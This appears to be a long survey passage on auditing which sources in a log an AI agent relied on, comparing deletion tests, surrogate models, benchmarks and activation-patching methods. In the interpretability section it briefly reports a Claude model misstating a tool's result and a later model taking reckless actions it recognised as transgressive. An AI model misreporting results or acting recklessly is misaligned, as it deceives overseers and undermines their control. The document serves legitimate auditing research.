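In A3Bench, a benchmark that attaches an auditor's question to each agent action, Liu and colleagues openly use one model to score another's actions. The main test covers 1,041 of the benchmark's 1,396 questions, all about actions by GPT-4.1. Because GPT-4.1 is a closed model, every scoring method used a small open model with 2 to 3 billion parameters as a stand-in.

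Liu and colleagues' own method uses gradients. They give the stand-in the log and a choice between the agent's real action and an alternative that leaves out whatever the question is about, such as a particular booking number. Let *J* be the stand-in's preference for the real action, averaged over both orders of the options. An item with *n* scored tokens then gets the score

$$\sigma = \frac{1}{\sqrt{n}} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \lVert \nabla_{e_i} J \rVert_1 \; e^{R_i/\tau}$$

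The gradient term measures how sensitive the preference is to token *i*'s vector $e_i$. $R_i$ is the token's similarity to the words of the question, and $\tau$ sets how much that similarity counts. The method needs two forward passes through the model and one backward pass, however long the log is.

| Stand-in | Leave-one-out | ContextCite | Temporal gain | Gradient method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
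| Qwen 3.5 2B | 45.2% | 42.4% | 25.9% | 37.8% |
| Granite 3.3 2B | 32.5% | 37.6% | 0.1% | 57.3% |
| SmolLM3 3B | 34.3% | 36.9% | 6.5% | 53.5% |

The table shows how often each method ranked the annotated source first. With Granite, temporal gain ranked it first for only one question, although it ranked it in the top three for 42% of questions. Leave-one-out took 10 to 13 seconds per question, *ContextCite* 10 to 16, and the gradient method 2 to 3.

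The comparison favors the gradient method because only that method receives the auditor's question. An earlier version without the question had a lower average reciprocal rank than leave-one-out with Qwen (0.370 against 0.564) but a higher one with the other two stand-ins. A fairer test, which Liu and colleagues did not try, would also give leave-one-out the question, for example by measuring only the probability of the booking number when the question is about that number.

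Large commercial models were also asked to read each log and name the source. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right 60.4% of the time and took 14 seconds per question. A system that combined the three stand-ins, with a slightly larger model to settle disagreements, was right 64.5% of the time and took 7 seconds, and it did well on different questions than Claude did.

| Question | Combined stand-ins | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
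|---|---|---|
| Which policy governed the action? | 85.9% | 54.3% |
| Where did a detail come from? | 36.5% | 67.7% |
| How did an earlier failure spread? | 41.6% | 22.2% |
| What led to unsafe behavior? | 94.8% | 98.8% |

The stand-ins' overall lead is fragile. When Liu and colleagues left out the questions whose labels a reviewer had flagged, the stand-ins still led across all remaining questions, 70.4% to 67.9%, but Claude led on the average of the four question types, 66.4% to 65.0%.

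Claude reached these figures without deleting anything or measuring probabilities. GPT-4.1 was right 57.1% of the time when reading logs of its own actions. A careful reader can therefore do about as well on this benchmark as a method that measures a model's responses, so the benchmark may not test what the acting model relied on.

### Using one model to explain another

Auditors often have to use a stand-in model because some providers reveal the probabilities of only a few likely tokens and others reveal none. Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) had to exclude the Claude and GPT-5 families from *Surrogate Fidelity* for this reason.

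They tested how well one model's deletion scores predict another's, using eleven models and 3,270 yes-or-no questions about short passages. For each model they measured the log-odds of "true" over "false", written $\ell$, and the change $\Delta\ell$ when they deleted each sentence of the prompt. They then calculated two kinds of agreement between a stand-in *S* and a target *T*:

$$F_{\text{pred}} = r^2(\ell_S, \ell_T) \qquad F_{\text{attr}} = r^2(\Delta\ell_S, \Delta\ell_T)$$

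$r^2$ is the share of the variation in one model's values that a straight-line fit to another model's values explains. Across all pairs of models, the median $r^2$ was 0.718 for predictions and 0.451 for deletion scores. When an open model stood in for a closed one, the medians were 0.669 and 0.404. Random variation explains little of the disagreement between models, because repeated runs of the same model agreed closely. When the researchers deleted single words instead of sentences, agreement between open and closed models on the effects of deletion fell to 0.130.

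Chlenski and colleagues summarize this as models agreeing on the answer but often disagreeing on why. Their follow-up weakens the contrast, because much of the agreement on predictions comes from both models separating true statements from false ones. Among questions with the same correct answer that both models got right, the models agreed more on deletion scores than on log-odds. This result does not change the 0.404, which means that a typical open stand-in's deletion scores explain less than half of the variation in a closed model's.

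An auditor may only need the stand-in to identify the most important sentence. Qwen 2.5 14B and GPT-4o had the same top sentence for 82% of the third of questions on which Qwen's answer leaned most heavily on one sentence, and for 47% of the rest. In that third, choosing a sentence at random would have matched GPT-4o 29% of the time, and choosing the one that shared the most words with the question would have matched 63% of the time. Much of the agreement therefore doesn't require the stand-in to work like GPT-4o. Selecting the questions on which the stand-in was most confident did not improve agreement for any of the twelve pairs the researchers tried.

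Stand-ins did worst on the cases an auditor is most likely to investigate. When a closed model answered wrongly and Qwen made the same mistake, their top sentences matched within the top third 66% to 80% of the time. When Qwen answered correctly instead, they matched 40% to 49% of the time, so a stand-in that wouldn't have issued an improper refund is a poor guide to why the agent issued it.

A3Bench seems to support the opposite conclusion. For actions by Qwen 3.5 9B, an open model, Liu and colleagues could compare stand-ins with Qwen itself. Two Granite models reproduced Qwen's actions much less often than Qwen did, yet their gradients ranked the annotated sources higher. Liu and colleagues conclude that a good stand-in need not behave like the agent. That is reasonable if the goal is to match the labels, but if the labels recorded what Qwen had relied on, we would expect Qwen's own gradients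 to rank the sources better. The gradient method also did poorly with the smaller Qwen model, so the result may partly reflect something peculiar to Qwen models.

### What the labels measure

In all three tests of agents' actions, the labels come from reading the log. The five annotators in Qian and colleagues' study judged which sentences probably mattered. For the long-horizon benchmark, a language model wrote the labels, automatic checks confirmed their format, and a language model reviewed their meaning. The researchers also mention human review but don't describe it. GPT-5.6 drafted the A3Bench labels, and people with experience of agents checked them. None of the three groups tested its labels by altering a source and rerunning the agent.

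In Jacovi and Goldberg's terms, agreement with such labels shows that a score is plausible, not that it is faithful. Pakhomov and Nijkamp object similarly to labels that explain agents' failures. They argue that someone reading a finished transcript can't distinguish what caused a failure from what merely coincided with it.

A deletion score can therefore identify the text an agent used and still be marked wrong. In the ZIP code example from A3Bench, the label is step 12, but the stand-ins chose step 17, where the agent reused the code. If the agent copied the code from step 17, the stand-ins found the text it relied on, but the benchmark counted their choice as an error. Of the combined system's errors about where a detail came from, 73.3% were choices of a later mention. The label still correctly answers the auditor's question, which asked where the code first appeared.

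A score can also match a label because both follow the same surface cues. An annotator looking for the policy behind a cancellation will probably look for text about cancellations, and the gradient method's $R_i$ term is higher for words that resemble the question. Position is another cue, since 38% of the sources in the long-horizon benchmark come immediately before the action. Pakhomov and Nijkamp found a clear artifact of benchmark design in a different safety benchmark. Replies from online services carried 84.9% of the successful attacks, but this mostly reflected the benchmark's design, since services also carried 84.6% of the tasks. The figure therefore doesn't show that agents are especially vulnerable to attacks from services.

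The labels are uncertain even as interpretations of a log. For *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), a benchmark of failures by teams of agents, experts independently marked the step where a failure began. Their agreement was 0.64, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Two reviewers of A3Bench agreed on 97.2% of a shared sample, but they were judging labels someone had already proposed, which makes agreement easier.

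In *DoVer*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) reviewed 29 cases from Who&When, an earlier benchmark of agents' failures, and considered the labels uncertain in 14, including seven where they found no clear error at the labelled step. GPT-5 identified the labelled step in 53% of the cases with clear labels and 7% of the uncertain ones. Many of the uncertain logs contained several attempts at the task, each with its own mistake. Ma and colleagues also found that several different changes could each repair the same failed run, which means that a benchmark that accepts only one answer will mark some good answers wrong.

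Researchers can test labels by intervention. In *TrajAudit*, Wang, Xie and Huo (2026) labelled the earliest decisive mistake in 102 failed runs by coding agents. For a random 30 of them, annotators corrected the labelled step, left everything before it unchanged and let the agent continue. All 30 runs succeeded. Chance recovery at a rate like the 27.7% that Canale and Soulis measured couldn't plausibly produce this result. But a correct plan introduced at many other points may also make a run succeed, and annotators didn't try similar corrections at other steps for comparison. Wang and colleagues accept that the test doesn't show the labelled step was the only cause.

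Researchers can also create the cause themselves. Pakhomov and Nijkamp describe Who&When Pro, a benchmark whose developers obtained 12,326 labels by replaying runs and inserting one error into each. Shah's synthetic tests also have known answers by design. Neither covers ordinary, successful actions such as a refund. For those, researchers would need to change a source and rerun the agent many times.

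For now, the scores are more useful for deciding what to test than for certifying what an agent used. On A3Bench, the gradient method put the annotated source among its top five items for 81% to 87% of questions. An auditor could then test every combination of those five items in 32 runs, instead of the millions that a typical full log would require. The shortlist would miss the annotated source for the other 13% to 19% of questions, and it could also omit a source that the agent used but no annotator would have picked.

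## Tracing evidence by changing a model's internal activations

Deletion tests can't distinguish the two refund models that give the same output for every combination of reports. One always draws on both the order record and the courier's email, while the other uses the email only if the record shows no loss. An investigator has to look inside the network to find the difference.

*Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) defines mechanistic interpretability as studying a network's inner computations and translating them into algorithms that people can understand. It distinguishes methods that only observe the network from methods that change something inside it. An audit of evidence needs methods that change the network, because a model can hold information without acting on it. In *Computation, Not Memory* (Mouseli and Moayedi, 2026), agents managed a set of files while background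 events locked and unlocked them. When the agents acted without writing out their reasoning, their answers about which files were locked depended on different parts of the prompt than their commands did.

### Activation patching

A language model processes text in layers. At each layer, it computes a list of numbers, called an activation, for every token. Attention heads carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, and other components transform the activation at each token. The final token's activation at the last layer determines which token the model is likely to write next.

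Activation patching replaces one of these activations with its value from another run. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026), a browser tool for teaching the method, illustrates it with two prompts. A model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The investigator saves the activations from the first prompt, runs the second for comparison, then runs the second again with one saved activation inserted. If the model now predicts "Paris", that activation was enough to change the answer.

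To apply this to the refund agent with a single order record, the investigator needs a second log that differs only in what the record shows. *Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (2026), for example, alters the relevant fact and keeps the prompt's format and length the same, so that any change in the output comes from that fact. The test then takes three runs:

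1. In the clean run, the model receives the original log. The refund probability is 0.95, so the log-odds are 2.94.
2. In the corrupted run, the record shows no loss. The probability is 0.05 and the log-odds are −2.94.
3. In the patched run, the model receives the corrupted log again, but the investigator replaces one activation with its value from the clean run.

With $\ell$ for the log-odds, the normalized score that van Dort and Heuss used in their study of citations becomes

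$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\ell_{\text{patched}} - \ell_{\text{corrupted}}}{\ell_{\text{clean}} - \ell_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

If the patched run has log-odds of 1.47 (a refund probability of about 0.81), the recovery is (1.47 + 2.94)/(2.94 + 2.94) = 0.75. Patching that one activation restores three-quarters of the difference in log-odds between the two logs.

Repeating the test at different layers and tokens shows where the information travels. *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* (2026) compared prompts in which the main verb was an instruction either to analyze something or to carry it out. The effect of patching moved from the verb in earlier layers to the final token in later ones. Inserting the final token's activation at layer 24 made the model call a tool on 100% of the test prompts. This shows that the decision had reached the final token by that layer. The earlier effect at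 the verb is more useful for tracing where the decision came from, because the layer 24 activation is so close to the output.

An investigator can also do the reverse and insert a corrupted activation into the clean run, to see whether the behavior depends on that component. The two tests can give very different results. Van Dort and Heuss found that corrupting one attention head removed more than 60% of the model's tendency to cite, but restoring a single component typically recovered only 10% to 30%. We would expect this pattern when several conditions must all hold, as with the agent that requires two reports. If either report is enough, restoring one pathway should bring back the refund, and corrupting one should change nothing.

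### Following a path through the network

Patching an activation also changes every later computation that depends on it. Path patching instead changes only what one component passes to another. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) used it to study how a model recalls which object is in a box. One group of attention heads passes on the object's position, and a group in later layers uses that position to find the object and raise the probability of its name.

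These methods are based on causal mediation analysis, which separates direct from mediated effects, as it does for an agent's steps. Here the mediators are components of the network. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) describes the change in output after patching a component as that component's indirect effect.

Causal abstraction tests a hypothesis about a model's whole computation. The investigator writes a short program that might describe what the model does and matches each variable in the program to a part of the network. They then swap the activations of those parts between runs, which is called an interchange intervention. If the hypothesis is right, each swap changes the model's output in the same way that swapping the matching variable changes the program's output. The two refund models are simple enough to write as such programs.

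### Separating the two refund models

Suppose the investigator has found two internal values that feed into the decision. *R* is 1 if news of a loss has arrived from the order record, and *E* is 1 if it has arrived from the courier's email. Each is otherwise 0. Both models have a refund probability of 0.95 if at least one value is 1, and 0.05 if both are 0.

The models differ only in how they set *E*. In the model that reads both reports, *E* is 1 whenever the email describes a loss. In the fallback model, *E* is 1 only if the email describes a loss and *R* is 0. When the log contains both reports, *R* is 1 in both models, but *E* is 1 in the first model and 0 in the fallback model.

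The investigator first corrupts the record's pathway by setting *R* to 0 while holding *E* at its actual value. In the model that reads both, *E* is 1, so the refund still goes ahead. In the fallback model, *E* is held at 0, so the decision receives no evidence of a loss and the refund probability falls to 0.05. The investigator then sets *E* to 0 while holding *R* at 1, and both models still issue the refund.

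| Intervention | Refund probability, reads both | Refund probability, fallback |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Set *R* to 0, let *E* respond | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Set *E* to 0, let *R* respond | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Set *R* to 0, hold *E* | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Set *E* to 0, hold *R* | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Set both to 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Unlike the model that reads both reports, the fallback model responds asymmetrically. A fallback model that checked the email first would show the opposite asymmetry. The last row is also necessary, because a model that ignored both reports would pass the two tests above it with the same 0.95.

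Patching one component at a time does not reveal the difference. If the investigator sets *R* to 0 and lets the rest of the network respond, the fallback model uses the email, *E* becomes 1 and the refund goes ahead. The record has a direct effect of −0.90 and a mediated effect of +0.90, so its total effect is zero. Mueller warns that interpretability researchers will systematically miss causes when several are each sufficient, as they are here. Path patching can avoid the problem by changing what *R* passes to the decision but not what it passes to the component that sets *E*.

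Holding *E* at its actual value applies the second condition of Halpern's 2015 definition. *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality* (2017) justifies holding variables fixed in this way because it keeps the imagined situation as close as possible to the real one. Under this definition, the record alone caused the fallback model's refund, while only the two reports together caused the other model's. If the models weren't allowed to use the courier's email, the auditor would have evidence that the fallback model followed the rule and the other model broke it.

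Finding *E* is the hard part. In the fallback model, the email's pathway is idle during the original run, so patching that run won't reveal it. The investigator has to find it using a log in which the loss appears only in the email, then assume that the same components would have carried the email's information in the original run. The pathways must also be separate enough to freeze one without freezing the other, which is guaranteed in the example but may not be true of a real network.

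### Competing sources in real models

The closest real test uses conflicting sources. *Who Wins the Conflict?* (Cho, Yoo and colleagues, 2026) tested two models that accept both sound and text. Each model received a recording and a written statement that contradicted it, and had to choose between the two answers. For example, one source might say that a man had been married three times and the other twice.

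For each kind of input, the researchers looked for a circuit, a subset of the model's components that could reproduce most of its behavior on that input. They then disabled the circuits during conflicts. The table shows the share of answers that followed the recording when the conflict was about a number.

| Model | Intact | Text circuit disabled | Audio circuit disabled | Both disabled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
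| Qwen2-Audio | 0.44 | 0.85 | 0.13 | 0.45 |
| Ultravox | 0.18 | 0.95 | 0.00 | 0.35 |

Ultravox rarely followed the recording, but it did so 95% of the time once the researchers disabled the text circuit. The information from the recording was therefore still available inside the model. Deleting the written statement from the prompt could have shown that Ultravox can use a recording without the statement, but not that the recording's content was still available when the statement was present.

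However, the two circuits shared between 54% and 89% of their combined components at the question and answer tokens, so it would be difficult to freeze one and change the other. The results also varied with the type of conflict. When the contradiction concerned a negation, disabling Qwen2-Audio's audio circuit slightly increased the share of answers that followed the recording, from 0.40 to 0.45. All these figures are averages over many questions, but an auditor would need the test to work on a single question.

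Other researchers have compared the influence of supplied documents with that of stored knowledge. In one example, van Dort and Heuss asked a model for the capital of Uganda and supplied either a relevant or an irrelevant document. The question's wording was the same in both cases, but patching the activation at "Uganda" in the *question* could restore or break the citation, so that activation must have carried information from the document. Patching can therefore trace a source's influence beyond the source's own text, which a deletion score can't do. But this result applies only to the citation, not the answer.

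*Memory vs. Context?* (2026) describes earlier work in which attention heads that favored memory and heads that favored context could switch roles after a slight change in the degree of conflict. An auditor therefore probably can't identify once which components handle memory and then reuse the result.

*Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (Aghzal, Geva and colleagues, 2026) applies these methods to an agent that browses live websites. At each step, the agent received a list of the actions available on the page, and 32.6% of its 2,071 actions weren't on the list. To test whether valid actions depended on the list, the researchers added random noise to the model's representation of it. The agent's choice changed only when it had no other source for the action. In about half of the valid steps, the agent had used the same page element before and could recover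 it from its history. Redundant sources can therefore make both internal tests and deletion tests unreliable.

They also studied the probability that the agent would write "Search", a common choice when the agent invented a page element. Corrupting the action list lowered this probability to 0.33, compared with about 0.67 when they corrupted the task description. Restoring the attention output at any one layer and position raised the probability by at most 0.075, so no single place in the network carried most of the list's influence. Restoring the full activation at the last layer raised it by 0.36, but this comes close to copying the original output.

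### Larger models and developers' audits

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that exact patching takes a separate run for each component. Llama 3.1 8B has 1,024 attention heads, so testing them all takes 1,024 runs for a single pair of prompts. Testing all the paths between heads in different layers would take more than 500,000 runs.

Attribution patching uses gradients to estimate all these effects at once. If *a* is an activation's current value, *a′* its replacement and *F* the output that the investigator is measuring, then

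$$\text{estimated effect} = (a' - a) \cdot \nabla_a F$$

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes this as a quick way to find candidates, which researchers then check with exact patching. The check is necessary because the estimates can be unreliable. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026), a study of models that control robots, the correlation between estimated and exact effects in one model was 0.089 and not statistically significant. Redundancy is a problem here too, because when either report is enough for a refund, a tiny change to one report's pathway barely affects the output, so both estimates may be close to zero.

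Attribution graphs are another approximation. Researchers train an additional network to re-express a model's activations as features, which are patterns that often correspond to a recognizable concept. They then map how strongly each feature contributes to other features and to the output for a particular transcript. Because the additional network reproduces the original model only approximately, a link in the graph is a hypothesis about the original model until someone tests it in that model.

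Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 describes a test in which a tool returned 492 as the answer to a math problem, but the correct answer was 491. Claude claimed that the tool had returned 491. Features related to deception were active, so the investigators wondered whether Claude was misrepresenting the result on purpose.

The attribution graph instead suggested that Claude had computed 491 while reading the question, before it called the tool, and that this result outweighed attention to the tool's reply, which favored 492. Anthropic concluded that the substitution came from the earlier computation, not from an intention to deceive. However, features related to deception became active after Claude wrote 491, which suggests that it then recognized its report as false.

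The log alone showed that 491 hadn't come from the tool's reply. Deleting the reply would probably have left Claude's answer at 491, but couldn't have shown whether Claude worked it out before or after calling the tool. The graph addresses that question, but only for a single transcript. Anthropic's account of the case mentions no follow-up test that suppressed the earlier computation to see whether Claude would then report 492.

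In later audits, Anthropic also examined the internals of models acting as agents, but the published examples mostly concern what the model was aware of. In its June 2026 assessment of Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic reported that interpretability analyses showed the model was aware that some of its reckless actions were transgressive. *White-Box Interpretability*, a third-party summary of the company's work on Claude Mythos Preview, lists features for "strategic manipulation" and "security bypass" and describes using gradients to find which features had a causal effect. Auditors could use these methods to trace an action to a particular document or message, which is a different question from whether the model knew it was breaking a rule.

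### Deletion and patching compared

| | Deletion test | Internal intervention |
|---|---|---|
| What the investigator changes | Text in the log | Activations while the model processes the log |
| Question | Would the output change without this source? | Which components carried the source's influence to the output? |
| Access | Output probabilities, or repeated runs through an API | The model's weights and activations |
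| Cost | One run per source, plus one with the full log | One run per component or path, or fewer with gradients |
| Long trajectories | Can rerun all the later steps | Usually examines one token at one step |
| Contrast | The source against a gap or replacement text | One log against another with the same structure |

Many outside auditors can't use internal methods because they lack access to the model's internals. Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, point out that this research is often motivated by safety concerns about powerful models, many of which companies keep closed. They also object that many studies examine only the next token, while people use models to write long passages. If an agent issues a refund, for example, an investigator who measures only the token that names the refund tool would miss any influence on the amount.

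Patching also requires two comparable runs, which are hard to get for long trajectories. Aghzal and colleagues tried to create pairs by removing the agent's chosen action from the list, but the agent then invented an action in only 38% of cases, and the two runs diverged after one step. Patching the last step of a finished log leaves the agent's earlier note, "parcel lost, refund due", in place. Like rescoring the log, it would therefore miss any influence the order record had through that note.

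The results of both methods depend on what the investigator compares the source with, but this choice is especially important in patching. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) changes either the label or the content of the correct answer in multiple-choice questions, and notes that the altered prompt in effect defines the task being studied. For the agent that refunds anyone who uploads a receipt, patching between two different receipts would show no effect, although deleting the receipt stops the refund. *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* (2026) adds that patching results can change with the metric and the size of the patched component.

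No published study appears to have run deletion and patching on the same agent decisions and checked both against a known source. Abbas and colleagues came close when they compared ways to identify remembered claims in answers based on retrieved documents. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, leave-one-out scored 0.54 to 0.67 depending on the model, and *ContextCite* scored 0.51 on the one model they tried. But they didn't run any method that examines attention or other internal activations.

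*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) compared changes to text with changes to activations. Editing an agent's written reasoning strongly affected its actions. Adding a direction associated with an action to the model's activations produced that action in only 3.6% of cases, the same rate as a random direction. This was a weaker test than patching in a value from another run, and the study acknowledges that the model may still have used the information at that location.

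*Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026) changed a prompt, then patched the locations that an attribution method had flagged as important. Patching them all together reproduced 16.2% of the prompt change's effect in one model and 19.3% in another. Patching the same number of random locations reproduced much less, so the flagged locations mattered, but most of the effect must have passed through other parts of the model.

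A fair comparison would need agents whose use of each source is already known. Aghzal and colleagues found no interpretability benchmark for agents, and their own study had no record of which input the agent relied on for a given action.

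## Whether internal interventions avoid the same problems

An internal intervention leaves no gap in the agent's log, but it can put the network into a state that no log would produce. Later layers may respond arbitrarily to an activation unlike any in training, just as a model may to a log with a missing record. Like logs, networks also contain redundancy, because several components can do the same job.

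### States that no input produces

*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives a geometric example. Suppose two numbers inside a model always fall within a disc of radius 1 when the model reads ordinary text. They are (1, 0) in one log and (0, 1) in another. If an investigator patches only the first number from the first log into the second, the result is (1, 1), which is about 1.41 from the center and so outside the disc. Grant and colleagues prove that, for almost any shape of region, patching single numbers will eventually produce a point outside it. Switching components off can also produce values that don't occur on ordinary text. Mueller describes two neurons whose joint values always lie on a circle, so setting both to their averages puts them at its center.

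A test can still be valid when an intervention produces an unnatural activation. Grant and colleagues call the change harmless if whatever is unusual about the activation doesn't affect the output of later layers, and pernicious if it activates a pathway that the model doesn't use on ordinary inputs. Whether this distinction matters depends on the claim being tested. A developer who only wants to stop improper refunds may not need to know which pathway an intervention uses, but an auditor who wants to know how the agent decided does.

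### A dormant pathway

Investigators often patch a single direction within an activation, meaning one weighted combination of its numbers, because models seem to store many features this way. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show how this can mislead, using a tiny network that copies its input *x* to its output *y*:

$$h = (x, 0, x), \qquad y = 0 \cdot h_1 + 2h_2 + h_3$$

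The third number carries *x* to the output. The first also holds *x* but does not affect the output. The second would affect the output if it changed, but it is 0 for every input.

Suppose an investigator takes a run with an input of 1 and patches in values from a run with an input of 5. Patching $h_3$ changes the output to 5, as it should. But patching the direction that combines $h_1$ and $h_2$ equally also changes the output to 5. The two runs differ by 4 in $h_1$ and have the same $h_2$, and the patch splits that difference between them, adding 2 to each. The activation becomes (3, 2, 1) and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The patch produces the expected output by changing $h_2$, which is always 0 on real inputs.

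Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2. The model reads an unfinished sentence in which Mary and John visit a store and John hands milk to someone, and it should complete the sentence with "Mary". The researchers tried to make it prefer "John" by patching in activations from a sentence with the names in the other order. The table shows how much of the model's log-odds preference for the right name each patch removed. The MLP is a component that transforms each token's activation, and the residual stream is the running total to which every layer adds its output.

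| Patch | Preference removed | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP activation in one layer | −8% | 0.0% |
| One direction in that MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction, without the part that later layers ignore | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| One direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction, without the part that later layers ignore | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Patching the whole MLP activation slightly strengthened the right answer, so the direction's large effect is suspicious. Most of that effect also depended on a part of the direction that can't influence the output by itself. The direction in the residual stream passed the same check.

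### The dispute over the illusion

Some of the researchers who developed the search method behind these directions reject the word "illusion". In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) apply the same check to $h_3$ in the tiny network. When they remove the part that has no effect on the output, patching $h_3$ raises the output from 1 to only 1.8, a fifth of the full effect, so the direction that actually carries the value would fail the check.

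That figure depends on scaling. Makelov and colleagues define a patch using a direction of length 1, and the remaining part of $h_3$ is shorter than that. If it is rescaled to length 1, patching along it moves the output all the way to 5, so $h_3$ passes. But the misleading direction passes too, because only one direction in this network affects the output and both remaining parts point along it. Without rescaling, the misleading direction keeps 40% of its effect and $h_3$ keeps 20%. The check can't separate the two in the tiny network with either scaling, which supports Wu and colleagues' conclusion with a different argument. It did separate the two directions in GPT-2, where they can differ in far more ways.

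GPT-2 answers 91.6% of these prompts correctly, so Wu and colleagues also consider a patch that flips 4.2% of answers a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had argued that a component responsible for half of the log-odds is important even if it can't flip the answer alone, since three such components together would. Wu and colleagues also object to an experiment in which Makelov and colleagues fitted a direction to a single pair of facts. Such a direction may only return the other run's answer, so Wu and colleagues want investigators to fit directions on many examples and test them on new ones. The same objection applies to an auditor who searches for a direction that reverses one particular refund, because that direction is also fitted to a single pair of logs.

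### Planted pathways

In ordinary models, nobody knows which successful patches work for the right reason. Liu and Chen (2026) avoided this problem in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* by adding hidden pathways to four language models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. The pathways stay inactive on every test prompt, so the models behave as before. After each patch, they could switch the pathways off and see whether the result changed.

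In one task, the models chose between "he" and "she" after prompts such as "The king from Paris said that". An automated search looked for the direction whose patch best reversed the answer. For the three most easily detected kinds of planted pathway, 81% to 100% of the successful patches got more than half of their decision margin from the planted pathway, which means the search had found the shortcut instead of the model's own mechanism.

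A safeguard that rejects patches for moving an activation far from its normal values did worse than chance for every model on this task, scoring 0.21 to 0.46 where 0.5 is chance. Patches that worked through a planted pathway tended to stay closer to normal activations than genuine ones did. A penalty on unusual activity in later layers worked better. In GPT-2, it cut the share of successes that relied mainly on the easily detected pathways from nearly all to under 5%.

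Liu and Chen then looked for similar problems in unmodified models. At most 0.8% of successful standard patches depended on neurons outside their normal range, and none of the patches that replaced a whole activation did. But when a search in Qwen2.5-7B had to avoid the main signal, about 30% of its successes on a grammar task looked suspicious. Their detector also caught at most 2.6% of the wrong-mechanism successes when a planted pathway kept every neuron within its normal range, so subtler cases could be common but undetected. For now, an auditor has more reason to trust a patch that replaces a whole activation than a direction that an algorithm chose because it gave the desired answer.

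### Errors in the gradient shortcut

Attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate the effects of many patches at once, adds an error of its own. It assumes that the output keeps changing at its initial rate as the activation moves. In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) write the error as

$$\text{error} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top} H \delta + \text{higher-order terms}$$

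where $\delta$ is the change in the activation and *H* contains the second derivatives of the output, which describe how the rate itself changes. If the output is $a^2$ and *a* moves from 1 to 3, for example, the gradient predicts a rise of 4. The true rise is 8, and the correction supplies the missing 4.

Most of the error in the gradient estimate came from how later layers respond to the patch. Earlier fixes were based only on the patched component, whose curvature had almost no correlation with that of the whole network. In one GPT-2 test, an attention head ranked 7th by exact patching but 27th by the gradient estimate, and the correction moved it up to 12th.

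The improvement varied greatly. For the five most important components, a five-step version of the correction reduced the average error from 18.1% to 3.0% on GPT-2's name task, but only from 53.2% to 48.7% when Llama 3.1 8B recalled facts. Even a perfect correction would only match exact patching, which still misses redundant pathways when it changes them one at a time.

### Components that compensate

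A network sometimes reacts to the loss of one component by relying more on others. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) replaced the output of single layers in a 7-billion-parameter model while it recalled facts. When they disabled an attention layer, a later attention layer often contributed more to the original answer. Some later MLP layers, which normally lower the leading token's score, also lowered it less.

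In the middle layers, these changes together restored about 70% of the lost score. If one of these layers contributes 2.0 to a token's score, disabling it would lower the score by only about 0.6, so an investigator who measured importance by disabling layers would underestimate its contribution. Similarly, when the coding agents refetched deleted tool outputs, they obscured the effect of the deletion.

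Researchers had suspected that such backups come from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network. McGrath and colleagues rule out dropout as a general explanation because this model was trained without it. An investigator can prevent compensation by holding later layers at their original values, but this combines activations that would not normally occur together.

*Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats* (Ye, 2026) shows how much testing components one at a time can miss. Ye trained ten very small, four-layer models to sort lists of numbers, then disabled components that had large gradients but seemed unimportant. Disabling them one at a time lowered accuracy by an average of 3.1 percentage points, while disabling them together lowered it by 43.8 points. In one model, disabling them one at a time raised accuracy by half a point on average, but disabling them all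 lowered it from 73% to zero.

Ye describes the joint damage as 14 times what the single tests predict, but this compares the damage from disabling several components with the average damage from disabling one. The models had an average of about 3.5 attention heads of this kind. If the joint test disabled all of them, the single results would add up to about 11 points, and the joint damage would be about four times that. This is still strong evidence of redundancy, though only in tiny models trained on one task.

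Mueller explains how testing components one at a time can miss such causes. Suppose two neurons each push a third close to its maximum. Disabling either one barely changes the third, so neither seems to matter. Pre-emption is easier to uncover, because an investigator can disable the active component and see which one takes over. With overdetermination, the first round of tests doesn't show where to look next. Mueller recommends testing sets of components and also activating components that are normally inactive. By 2024, when Mueller was writing, researchers had found pre-emption in large language models but not true overdetermination. Mueller also noted that components often add to each other's effects instead of duplicating them.

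Testing sets of components inside a network is much harder than testing sets of entries in a log. In Llama 3.1 8B, the attention heads alone form about 178 million sets of three.

Mueller also warns against concluding that A caused C because A caused B and B caused C. For example, a hiker sees a falling boulder, ducks and survives. The boulder caused the ducking and the ducking saved the hiker, but the hiker would also have survived if no boulder had fallen. Similarly, an auditor who showed that a document affected one component, and that the component affected the refund, would still have to test whether the document affected the refund.

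### 15,840 analyses of one behavior

A certificate also requires that a second auditor can reproduce the result. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) tested this for circuits in GPT-2 small, using the task with Mary and John. Mahale varied seven choices an analyst has to make, such as how to disable components, which metric to use and how to word the prompts, and took every option from published software.

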